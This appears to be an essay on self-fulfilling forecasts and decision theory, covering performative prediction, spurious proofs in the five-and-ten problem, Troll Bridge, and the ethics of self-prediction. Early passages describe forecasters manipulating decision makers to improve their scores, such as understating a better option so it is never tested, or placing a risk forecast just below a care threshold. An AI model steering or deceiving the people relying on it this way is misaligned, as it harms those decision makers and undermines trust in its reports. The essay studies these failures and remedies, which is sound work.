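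Some forecasts avoid this problem. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers forecasts that are scored by squared error and used by a policymaker. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, the best forecast is unbiased. If the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased, because the forecaster accepts some bias to make the outcome less variable. With a yes-or-no choice, the forecaster always has this incentive, since the choice's variability depends on its probability.

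The best-scoring forecast can also do serious harm. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for them is correct, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is as close to 90% as the forecaster can get without triggering the extra care. The patients then don't get that care, and their risk of death stays at 90%.

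One remedy is to stop the forecaster from taking its own influence into account. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study training methods that do this. One such method treats the latest results as given, finds the best forecast for them, and repeats the process. For the user who eases off, a forecast that starts at 90% moves to 36%, then 68.4%, 49% and 60.6%, and eventually settles at 56.25%. For the contrarian, the forecast would alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

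### Forecasting the result of each option

*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a simple way to forecast correctly in some cases where no single figure would be correct. Suppose officials impose a lockdown if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%. The true probability is 80% without a lockdown and 25% with one, so any single figure they read will be wrong. But the forecaster can give them both probabilities, each with its condition, and these are correct whatever the officials decide.

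This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the lockdown, so once we know whether there was a lockdown, the forecast makes no further difference. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists when this kind of screening off holds. They also prove that a causal diagram, which shows only which variables can affect which, can't guarantee a correct forecast without it, because some set of probabilities consistent with the diagram leaves none.

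This result helps people who want to know what their options would lead to. It helps less with forecasting the choice itself, because there may be nothing between reading the forecast and choosing to screen off the choice from the forecast. The running app could show the contrarian a full list of what she would do after each possible forecast, but she could then react to the list.

Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new reason to lie. Hudson gives an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks the better option and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the worse one, which is easier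 to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody discovers the lie, because the better option is never tried.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each relative to the others. With two forecasters, each receives its own score minus its rival's. Steering the decision maker towards a predictable option no longer helps, because it raises both scores equally. And if one forecaster understates the better option, the other can tell the truth about it, get the decision maker to choose it, and outscore its rival. Hudson proves that the decision maker then gets the best option in every equilibrium, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can do this.

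The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In Hudson's experiments, which used a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, this kind of competition made the models' forecasts more accurate and improved the decision maker's results. It also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. It is still unclear whether competition would work as well in realistic settings.

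Boeken and his colleagues propose another solution that needs only one forecaster. They remove the part of the loss that comes from unpredictability and score only the gap between the forecast and the true probability. For the user who eases off, the loss becomes (*p* − *f*(*p*))², which is zero only at 56.25%. But someone has to estimate the true probability from results, and the method needs at least two observations for each option people might take. It could work for an app with records of many mornings, but not for a forecast of a choice that one person makes only once.

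### When the forecaster can choose what happens

These scoring methods reward correct forecasts, but for the conformist, either of two forecasts would be correct. She runs if the app shows 100% and stays at home if it shows 0%, so whoever chooses the number decides whether she runs and is right every time. If the app showed 100% on weekdays and 0% at weekends, she might think it had learned her habits. She can't tell from its perfect record whether it discovered what she was going to do or caused her to do it.

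The pauper deciding whether to buy armour could be in the same position. Suppose he follows CDT and uses a published forecast as his probability of buying it. He buys it if the forecast is above 20% and keeps his money if it is below, so forecasts of 100% and 0% both come true. An armourer who published the forecasts could get him to buy armour by forecasting 100%, and the forecast would be correct.

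The app can influence other users too, but its forecasts become less accurate when it does. By changing the number it shows, it can make the user who eases off run anywhere from 30% to 90% of the time, but only one forecast is correct. It can control the contrarian completely by predicting the opposite of what it wants her to do, but then it is always wrong. Checking the app's accuracy would expose this kind of control, but not its control over the conformist.

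A smooth reaction can have several fixed points only if *f* somewhere rises at least as fast as *p*. If raising the forecast by ten points always raises someone's chance of acting by less than ten points, she has only one correct forecast. Bank runs are a natural exception, because depositors have good reason to withdraw their money if they expect others to. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run, its readers react, and the correct forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%.

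A forecaster scored by Brier loss would choose none of these. Its best forecast is a 100% chance of a run, which makes the true probability 94.6%. Even if it had to choose a correct forecast, 10% and 90% would score equally well, so the score would give it no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

Training that ignores the forecast's influence doesn't favour either outcome, but the result then depends on the first forecast. If it is 50%, later forecasts fall towards 10%, and if it is 65%, they rise towards 90%. The forecaster no longer has a reason to steer the depositors, but they may still lose their money because the first forecast was too high.

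## What goes wrong when an agent can prove what it will do?

The conformist runs or stays at home according to the forecast she reads, so a forecast of 0% or 100% is self-fulfilling. A program that has its own source code can get into a similar position without an app, because it may be able to prove what it will do. In the standard example, the five-and-ten problem, a program has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. There is no predictor and nothing else is at stake. The program should take the $10, but some reasonable-looking programs take the $5.

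The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the mistake. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes whatever is worth most, so it infers that $5 must be worth more than $10 in this case, and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant make the problem precise with two short programs. One represents the universe and pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The other is the agent, which has the code of both. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be $0, $5 or $10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. If its time runs out first, it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, even though we would expect the search to fail because the $10 bill is worth more.

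### True statements about acts that won't happen

In ordinary speech, "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" is a claim about what would happen. In the logic these programs use, "if A, then B" is a material implication, which rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. The statement is therefore true whenever A is false, whatever B is.

| Statement | If the agent takes the $5 | If the agent takes the $10 |
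|---|---|---|
| If it takes the $5, it gets $5 | true | true |
| If it takes the $10, it gets $10 | true | true |
| If it takes the $10, it gets $0 | true | false |
| If it takes the $5, it gets $0 | false | true |

The third statement is a spurious counterfactual when the agent takes the $5. It is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it is useless for deciding whether to take the $10. Taking the $10 would make the statement false, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows how an agent that wants money can still prove it.

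### Löb's theorem

Formal systems such as Peano arithmetic can express claims about their own proofs. We might expect such a system to be able to prove, for any statement *P*, that if *P* is provable then *P* is true. Löb showed that it can prove this only for statements that it can also prove outright. With □*P* for "*P* is provable", the theorem is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the system can prove □*P* → *P*.

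1. Let *S* be a sentence equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*".
2. If *S* is provable, the system can prove both *S* and the fact that *S* is provable. Together these give *P*, so *P* is provable too.
3. By assumption, if *P* is provable, then *P*. So if *S* is provable, then *P*.
4. Step 3 has just proved *S*. The system can therefore also prove that *S* is provable, and from these two facts it proves *P*.

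Löb's theorem is easy to misuse. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* poses a puzzle that seems to show that every statement without a proof is true, including 2 = 1. The mistake is to think that □*P* → *P* only has to be true, when the system has to be able to prove it. If arithmetic is consistent, 2 = 1 isn't provable, so the statement "if 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1" is true, but arithmetic can't prove it.

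In the five-and-ten problem, let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. Then the agent, which searches for long enough, finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and takes the $5.
2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of *P* is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
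3. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent's proof is correct because of what the agent does when it finds it, just as a forecast of 100% comes true when it is shown to the conformist. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

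Proofs that make themselves true can also be useful. Suppose two programs play a game in which each would gain by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. If each cooperates when it can prove that the other will, then a proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and the programs will find it if they search long enough.

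Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what each act yields and then take the better act, so its choice would depend on which proofs it found first. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that the bad argument requires such an agent to know a good deal about its own search. It has to know that if it could prove "if I take the $10, I get $0", it would find that proof before any proof of a different payoff. Otherwise it can't conclude from the existence of a proof that it will act on it.

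Looking at the shortest proofs first works in the simplest version of the problem, because the proof that the $10 bill pays $10 is short. But if the universe runs a long calculation before paying out the $10, that proof has to follow the calculation to the end. The spurious proof can skip the calculation, because the agent never starts it, so the spurious proof may now be shorter. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes this problem and adds that if the calculation ended by paying $0, the agent might take the $5 for the same bad reason and be right. Someone checking only its choices would then not notice the fault.

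### Newcomb's problem as a program

Vladimir_Nesov found the same fault in Newcomb's problem, written as a short program that works roughly like this:

```
prediction = agent()
choice     = agent()
opaque     = 1000000 if prediction is "one box", otherwise 0
payoff     = opaque if choice is "one box", otherwise opaque + 1000
```

The predictor runs the agent's own code, so the prediction and the choice always match. We can therefore prove, without knowing how the agent works, that it gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. An agent that proves these two statements first will take one box.

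But if the agent takes both boxes, it is also true that if it takes one box, it gets $0. A contrived proof system might put this statement at the top of its list, next to the one about getting $1,000 from both boxes. An agent that used this system would compare $0 with $1,000, take both boxes, and so make both statements true. It would end up with $1,000, like a follower of CDT, but without using the dominance argument. So the order in which the system proves statements matters, even if it proves only true ones.

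### Playing chicken

Nesov's repair applies the diagonal step to the agent's proofs about itself. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether its proof system can prove that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. This is known as "playing chicken with the universe".

In the simplest version, the agent has a provability oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement is provable. Suppose the agent's proof system could prove that taking one box yields $0. The system can also prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take one box, so the system could prove that too. But the agent would then take one box, as it threatened to, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do this, so there is no spurious proof to find, and the agent never has to carry out its threat.

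A real program has no oracle and can search only for a limited time. Nesov's version for such programs requires the programmer to know in advance that the honest proofs are at most *L* symbols long. The agent examines shorter proofs first, so it will decide by the time it has examined every proof of length *L*. If it could also find a spurious proof within that limit, the spurious and honest proofs could be combined into a proof, slightly more than 2*L* symbols long, that the agent won't perform the act. The agent should therefore play chicken with every proof up to that greater length. This takes much more computation, because doubling the length roughly squares the number of strings to check.

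A reader pointed out that the number of steps to guard is part of the agent's code, so raising it might also make the honest proofs longer. Nesov agreed. The honest proofs don't get longer in his Newcomb program, where they don't mention the agent's code, but they could in problems where they do mention it.

Benson-Tilsen asked whether a proof-searching agent could avoid playing chicken. His agent goes through the possible payoffs for each act in a known order and records the first one it can prove. He found that its choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it checks first for each act. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the $5 if it first checks $5 for the smaller bill and $0 for the larger, but it takes the $10 if it first checks anything above $5 for the larger bill. An agent that doesn't know the payoffs beforehand can guarantee the best choice only by checking the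 highest possible payoff first for every act.

This is another form of playing chicken. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't perform an act, it could also prove that the act would yield the highest payoff, and so it would have a reason to perform the act. The agents that faced a predictor, searched for proofs in Peano arithmetic or ZFC, and looked first for a proof of $1,001,000 have the same protection.

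The protection doesn't apply when an agent judges what other programs should do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that could output "high", "medium" or "low", for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but always outputs "low". An evaluator that looks for the highest payoff first can prove that the program never outputs "medium". It can therefore prove that if the program outputs "medium", the payoff is 3, and it may recommend "medium". Nothing prevents this mistake when the agent evaluates another program, whereas when it evaluates itself, the mistake would change its own act and make the proof system inconsistent.

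Benson-Tilsen finds playing chicken unsatisfying even for an agent that judges only itself, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge and might not keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version is to perform any act with probability zero, but in one framework this might only make the probability infinitely small instead of zero.

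### Why a little uncertainty isn't enough

The problem also arises in another form when an agent uses probabilities. If an agent has proved that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero. The EDT formula for the value of taking the $10 then divides zero by zero. People often suggest that a real agent would never be quite certain, since its hardware might fail.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that a small probability makes the calculation possible but doesn't make its result sensible. An agent that is 95% sure it is in the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole bad argument by assuming that it is. Another agent might almost always take the left path, and take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Taking the right path is then evidence of damage, and damaged agents tend to come to harm, so the right path looks bad however good it is and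 the agent keeps going left. Soares and Fallenstein note that when such an agent supposes that it takes the better act, it also concludes that it should pay a large sum to have itself reset.

An ordinary option-credence needn't cause this trouble. If the pauper is 80% sure he will buy armour, he can still work out what he would lose by going without it, because he knows what armour does in battle. Even a diner who is certain she will order red wine knows roughly what the white would be like. The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it infers the value of the $10 from the fact that it won't take it. People sometimes reason similarly without harm. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5, which is an odd prediction but still leads her to take the better option.

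### Learning by trying each act

An agent could also learn what its acts lead to by trying them. Under epsilon-exploration, it performs a random act in a small fraction of rounds. This gives every act a positive probability and bases the agent's expectations on experience. It works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it might conclude that taking the $10 is fine in exploratory rounds and disastrous in all others. One way to prevent this is to have the agent choose a different act whenever it becomes too sure of which one it will perform, which is a milder version of playing chicken.

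But exploration tests random acts, which nobody could have predicted, and a deliberate act may have different results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a security guard job. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A random theft might go well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it or might excuse it as a freak event, but a policy of stealing would cost it the job.

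Newcomb's problem shows how this can mislead an agent that learns. Suppose the predictor always foresees the agent's deliberate choices but can't foresee its random ones. An agent that normally takes one box gets $1,000,000, and when it randomly takes both it gets $1,001,000. It learns that taking both pays $1,000 more, so it switches. From then on it normally gets $1,000, and when it randomly takes one box it gets nothing, which seems to confirm the switch. Its records are accurate, but only about acts the predictor couldn't foresee. This is an extremal Goodhart effect, because the agent relies on cases unlike the one it faces.

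Forced exploration can also be dangerous. An agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of trying some act each round has about a 63% chance of trying it within 1,000 rounds. Demski's later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that if the agent could press a button that destroyed the world, it would eventually press it. Demski prefers agents that experiment only when what they might learn is worth the risk. But if such an agent wrongly believes an act is catastrophic, it may never find out.

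### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which playing chicken itself leads an agent to refuse a good act. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and wading through the stream 0.

In the first version, the agent uses Peano arithmetic to reason and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it can't prove a payoff for any action, it doesn't cross. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent can reason as follows.

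1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing yields something better. I would then have proved two different payoffs for an act that I do perform, so my logic is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, it does. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

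The agent therefore wades. That isn't clearly wrong, since an agent that acts only on proofs would have to prove its own logic consistent to know that the bridge is safe, and it can't. Its reasoning is harder to accept. It is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when we would expect it to be unsure. It also treats crossing as if that could make arithmetic inconsistent.

One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because a consistent agent of this kind couldn't have proved that crossing was a good idea. That seems a fair defence of the first version, but a second version uses an agent that can weigh risks. This agent chooses the act with the highest expected value and breaks ties by not crossing. To play chicken, it also performs any act it gives a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this last rule.

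Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Then it expects crossing to be worse than wading, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it can again prove that crossing yields −10, so it refuses to cross. Because of this proof, it refuses even if it is 99% sure that its logic is consistent, when we would otherwise expect it to value crossing at about 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. It would still refuse if being blown up lowered its score by only a millionth of a point.

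Stuart Armstrong objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does by default. Demski answered that we can change the troll to match. For example, if the agent crosses by default when there is a tie, the troll can blow up the bridge in that case too.

*Troll Bridge* compares the problem to the smoking lesion. The agent treats crossing as a symptom of a fault in itself, as the woman treats smoking as a symptom of her gene, although crossing doesn't cause the fault. The tickle defence seems less promising here, because the woman may be able to notice a craving, but a consistent proof system can't prove its own consistency. The agent's reasoning is also circular in a way that hers isn't. A chess player shouldn't reject a strong queen sacrifice on the grounds that she would have to be mad to play it, if she only thinks it mad because she has already rejected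 it.

Exploring doesn't help if the troll also counts random crossings as dumb. An agent that explores and uses a logical inductor to assign probabilities to mathematical statements may cross safely many times, collecting 10 points each time. Eventually it finds the proof based on Löb's theorem and stops crossing. The post states this result without proving it.

The logical agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at first, but a program that learns from rewards without reasoning about its own code can succeed or fail depending on its starting beliefs. If it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses deliberately, the troll leaves it alone, and it keeps crossing. If it expects crossing to go badly at first, it may fail, because the troll punishes every random attempt.

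The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs, but agents that follow it refuse to cross the bridge. Spurious proofs are much the more common problem, so Demski doesn't recommend dropping the rule until there is another way to block them. One candidate was to judge an act's consequences by comparing the lengths of proofs. Eisenstat's original example was designed to show that this fails too. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives that example as a bare program, without the troll.

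### Finding a better "if"

A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that this is unsurprising, because these programs use a logical "if" where they need a counterfactual one, and the five-and-ten problem shows where that substitution fails. This seems right, and the fix for the five-and-ten problem is easy. We can replace the agent in the universe's code with a program that always takes the $10, and see how much it gets.

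Substitution is harder to apply when the agent's code appears more than once. In the Newcomb program, replacing only the second call to the agent gives CDT's answer, and replacing both gives FDT's. If the predictor models the agent with different code, there may be no second call to replace. Benson-Tilsen accepts that substitution gives correct values in simple cases, but he searches for proofs because he wants agents that can recognise other copies of themselves by reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a program returned something other than its actual output, and they aren't sure that the question has a meaningful answer.

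Agents that reason under logical uncertainty face a further difficulty. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a version of the five-and-ten problem for agents that use a logical inductor. The inductor corrects its probabilities using observed outcomes, but it gets no feedback on acts the agent doesn't take, so a mistakenly low estimate of the value of taking the $10 can last forever. A comment on the post points out that agents with an oracle don't need an explicit chicken rule, and suggests that this difficulty comes from approximating such agents.

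*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes treating an agent's beliefs about what would happen as a separate kind of belief, not calculated from conditional probabilities. The main constraint is that when the agent performs an act, any result it believed the act would have must follow. Such an agent could prove that crossing the bridge yields −10 and still expect crossing to go well. It would then cross for an acceptable reason, so the proof based on Löb's theorem would fail at the step from "I can prove that crossing is bad" to "I won't cross unless something is wrong with me".

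Demski argues, however, that if an agent's expectations about what an act would lead to differ from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a series of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee a loss. He therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in situations that actually arise, but would let them differ in merely supposed ones, such as the first step of the Troll Bridge argument. The problem could be changed so that the troll blows up the bridge whenever the two would differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason as EDT does, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

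When he wrote this in 2021, he had not built such an agent. Its rules would need to be strong enough to bring the two kinds of expectation together as it gains experience, but not so strong that a proof that crossing is bad would always stop it from crossing.

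## Should you plan around a prediction that you will fail?

The agent at the troll's bridge refuses to cross because it treats crossing as a sign of a fault in itself. People also turn down good options because of their own faults, but they often have better evidence. A standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version to Holly Goldman in 1978. A graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees to review it and does, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If he agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. Nothing prevents him from writing it, but he predicts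 that he won't.

Suppose these outcomes are worth 10 if he writes the review, 0 if he declines, and −10 if he agrees but doesn't write it. If *p* is the probability that he would write it after agreeing, then

value of agreeing = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

If he treats the forecast as fixed, he should agree only if *p* is above 50%. At 30%, agreeing is worth −4, so he should decline. The threshold depends on the stakes. If a written review were worth 90, he should agree whenever *p* was above 10%.

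Even someone who thinks you can't predict a choice while deliberating about it can accept this calculation, because Procrastinate is predicting a later choice rather than the one he is making now.

### Actualism and possibilism

Moral philosophers disagree about whether the forecast should count, though both sides accept that Procrastinate is able to write the review. According to actualism, a person ought to do whatever would lead to the best outcome, given how he would actually behave afterward, so Procrastinate should decline. According to possibilism, he ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he could perform over his life. That series includes writing the review, so he should agree to do it.

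The strongest objection to possibilism is that following its advice can produce the worst outcome. If Procrastinate agrees today, as possibilism requires, the student will end up with no offer. The advice stays the same however bad that outcome is, even if its value is −10,000 instead of −10.

Possibilists answer that Procrastinate has an unconditional duty to agree and write the review, but also a conditional duty to decline given that he won't write it. The philosopher Fred Feldman adds that a friend may be right to advise him to decline even though he ought to agree. Suppose a child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and many lives depend on his turning right. We should tell him to turn left, but he still ought to turn right. This explains why good advice can be false, but it doesn't help Procrastinate much when he advises himself. He has to act on one duty or the other, and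 if he is sure he won't write the review, the conditional duty seems to be the one that matters.

Actualism faces the objection that it lets people escape their duties by having a bad character. In an extreme case, a murderer is able to kill nobody today or tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill no one else. Under actualism, he ought to kill someone today, although he could easily kill nobody.

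Jackson and Pargetter soften this by saying that what someone ought to do depends on which options we compare. If the options are agreeing and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. If they are whole courses of action, he ought to agree and write the review. He can't do both, but he can avoid doing anything wrong by agreeing and writing the review, because then it would be false that agreeing leads to failure, and he would have had no duty to decline. The drawback is that he ought to agree and write, yet it isn't true that he ought to agree. It is also unclear which of the two duties he should act on.

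Possibilism can excuse people too. Andy could play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and he could give money to charity tomorrow either way. Both plans are equally good, so possibilism, which ignores what he would actually do, permits the games. But Andy will give the money only if he reads Singer first, so possibilism lets him skip his best means of doing better.

Goldman came to think that the relevant options are those a person can secure by what he wants or decides now. Views of this kind are called securitism. If a firm decision today would get the review written, Procrastinate can't use his forecast as an excuse, because he can change it by deciding. If he would abandon the review whatever he decided today, writing it isn't yet one of his options. Securitism seems the most useful view here for someone using a forecast, although it still implies that the murderer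 should kill if no decision he could make today would restrain him tomorrow.

Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend another compromise, a hybrid view on which a person sometimes practically ought to do something wrong now to stop herself doing something worse later, even though the act is still wrong. *Probabilism* offers a middle way that fits the idea that freedom requires an open future. Most of the debate assumes that there is already a fact about what Procrastinate would do, but on this view there is only a probability that he would do it.

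### Managing a fault or giving in to it

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers a man who wants to phone his mother on Mother's Day but predicts that he will say something cruel. Sending an email instead seems responsible, but he could phone and be kind, so using the prediction as a reason not to phone looks like an excuse. White thinks people have to manage their own faults, and that this sometimes means settling for second best. The man can admit that he would be fully responsible for his cruelty while recognising that a resolution he makes now may not last once his mother is on the line.

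But expected value would also justify reasoning that White rejects. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal a friend's secret eventually, so he decides to tell it now, while doing so will make him popular. A dieter who expects to give up within weeks decides he may as well have the pizza. Both calculate correctly if their forecasts are right, but neither does anything to limit the harm his fault will cause.

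White proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint" to separate these cases from the email. A person may choose a second-best plan to avoid risking the worst one, but he may not count any reason that also favours the second-best plan over the best one. Sparing his mother's feelings passes this test, because a kind phone call would spare them too. Popularity fails it, because it also favours Pierre telling the secret over keeping it, and his duty to his friend outweighs it. Pierre's reason would be acceptable if he told the secret now to avoid blurting it out when it would do his friend more damage.

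The constraint can change the threshold for Procrastinate. Suppose agreeing also commits him to a dull meeting, whether or not he writes the review, and that this already lowers both values of agreeing above by 2. The meeting counts against agreeing even if he writes the review, so he has to leave it out. Agreeing then counts as 12*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 8, and he may decline only if *p* is below 40%. At 45%, he has to agree even though agreeing is worth −1 with the meeting included. This seems fair, because a more reliable professor would have to sit through the meeting too.

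In a harder case, a smoker called Patty is trying to quit but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and would then save about $10. White's constraint allows this, since saving money doesn't conflict with quitting for good. But having cigarettes in the house makes a relapse more likely. White isn't sure whether we need a further rule against such reasoning, because an expected value calculation may already show that it is mistaken. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her, throwing the pack away is worthwhile when it raises her chance of success by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Patty's mistake may simply be that she treats her chance of relapse as fixed, when keeping the pack raises it.

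### Intending what you may not do

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, object to using such forecasts as probabilities at all. Their example combines the uncertainties of Vavova's two marathon runners in one person. She has an 80% chance of getting a place by lottery and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. She can decide to run if she gets a place, but she can't sensibly decide to run if she runs. An injured ankle on the day would give her a reason to stay at home, but merely not feeling like running wouldn't.

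They also think using the 80% as a forecast gives her an incoherent view of the future, because she concludes both that she will run and that there is a 20% chance she won't. They suggest she treat her record as evidence of how difficult the project is. She can then ask whether it is worth the effort, and perhaps join a training group or prepare by watching films about runners. Once she has decided, she may believe she will run even if she lacks enough evidence to predict it, because her reasoning is supposed to settle what she does. They accept that the 20% chance of failure can prevent this belief from being knowledge, much as a record of arithmetic mistakes can prevent someone from knowing the result of a calculation she has done correctly.

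This is a good account of how to take on something difficult, but it leaves out what happens if the runner fails. A charity that will lose its place in the race if she drops out has reason to care whether the chance of that is 2% or 20%. In the same way, *p* matters to the student who needs Procrastinate's comments. Procrastinate can treat his record as a sign of difficulty when planning how to write the review, but he also needs it as a forecast when deciding whether to let the student depend on him.

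In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) thinks "difficulty" doesn't quite describe the reviewer's problem, because writing the review might be less trouble than any alternative if he could count on himself to do it. She approaches the subject through cases where people predict that they will do what they think they should. Someone may be certain that she will marry her partner and still have to decide to. A witness may agree to take the stand partly because she is certain that she will tell the truth.

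These cases show that a future choice can be certain and still be within the person's control. An outcome can also be uncertain but outside her control. For example, someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness no matter what she does. She should plan around the illness even though it is uncertain, whereas the bride would be foolish to assume her wedding will happen whatever she decides.

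In another of Hieronymi's examples, a woman pays neuroscientists to make her decide to go for a walk at 7:30 each morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the sofa, though she still expects to change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go, and gets up. Her forecast was right, but she still had to decide to go. A closer test of Levi's view is the case of a woman who is still deciding whether to adopt a child when a trusted friend tells her that she will. Hieronymi sees no reason why she must stop believing her friend in order to finish deciding.

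Hieronymi thinks Procrastinate's trouble is that he predicts a different choice from the one he now thinks he should make, not that he predicts his own choice at all. The best response is usually to find a way to change the forecast, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Suppose Procrastinate bets a colleague that he will finish, losing something worth 3 to him if he doesn't, and this raises *p* from 30% to 70%. Agreeing is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 13 = 3.1, so he should make the bet and agree. If he can't find anything that works, Hieronymi thinks he should decline, because merely resolving harder would be irresponsible when the student would suffer if he failed.

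### A forecast that stops collecting evidence

Declining removes the evidence that later forecasts need. Suppose Procrastinate wrote three of the first ten reviews he agreed to write, and has declined every request since because he predicts only a 30% chance that he would write the review. He may have become more reliable over the years, but his record can't show it. He has made no promises since then that he could keep or break, so the forecast looks safe even if it is out of date.

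This is an unusual Goodhart effect. Procrastinate's three-in-ten record was informative when he collected it, but by relying on it he stops the process that would have kept it up to date. The same thing happens in the five-and-ten problem when the logical inductor underestimates an act that the agent never takes. If he instead agrees only when he feels unusually confident, he gets new evidence, but only about those occasions.

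It can therefore be worth agreeing to a review that he will probably not write. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that he still writes 20% of the reviews he agrees to, or that he has improved and now writes 70%. His chance of writing the next one is 45%, so agreeing to it is worth −1. If he writes it, he should become 78% sure that he has improved. His chance of writing another then rises to 59%, which makes agreeing to the next request worth about 1.8. If he doesn't write it, he can go back to declining. Agreeing now therefore adds an expected 0.45 × 1.8, or about 0.8, for each later request, which outweighs the expected loss of 1 if he expects at least two more requests.

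The student in the trial may not care about improving Procrastinate's forecasts. Procrastinate could begin with something less important, or make sure that the student has another reader. But the safer he makes the trial, the less he may learn from it about an ordinary review. Finishing two pages for a student who doesn't depend on him isn't strong evidence that he would finish twenty pages for one who does. Similarly, a good record with money bet on it doesn't show what he would do without the bet.

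The dieter's record has a different fault. If he eats the pizza because he predicts that he will break his diet, he adds another failure to the record, which makes his next prediction more pessimistic. Like a forecast of 0% for the conformist, his prediction comes true partly because he acts on it. His record may accurately reflect how often he fails when he reasons this way, but he would fail less often if he stopped reasoning this way.

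### Does predicting an act make people do it?

Psychologists have tested whether asking people to predict their own behaviour changes it. In an experiment Steven Sherman published in 1980, people predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 49% said they would. When the whole group later received a real request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction.

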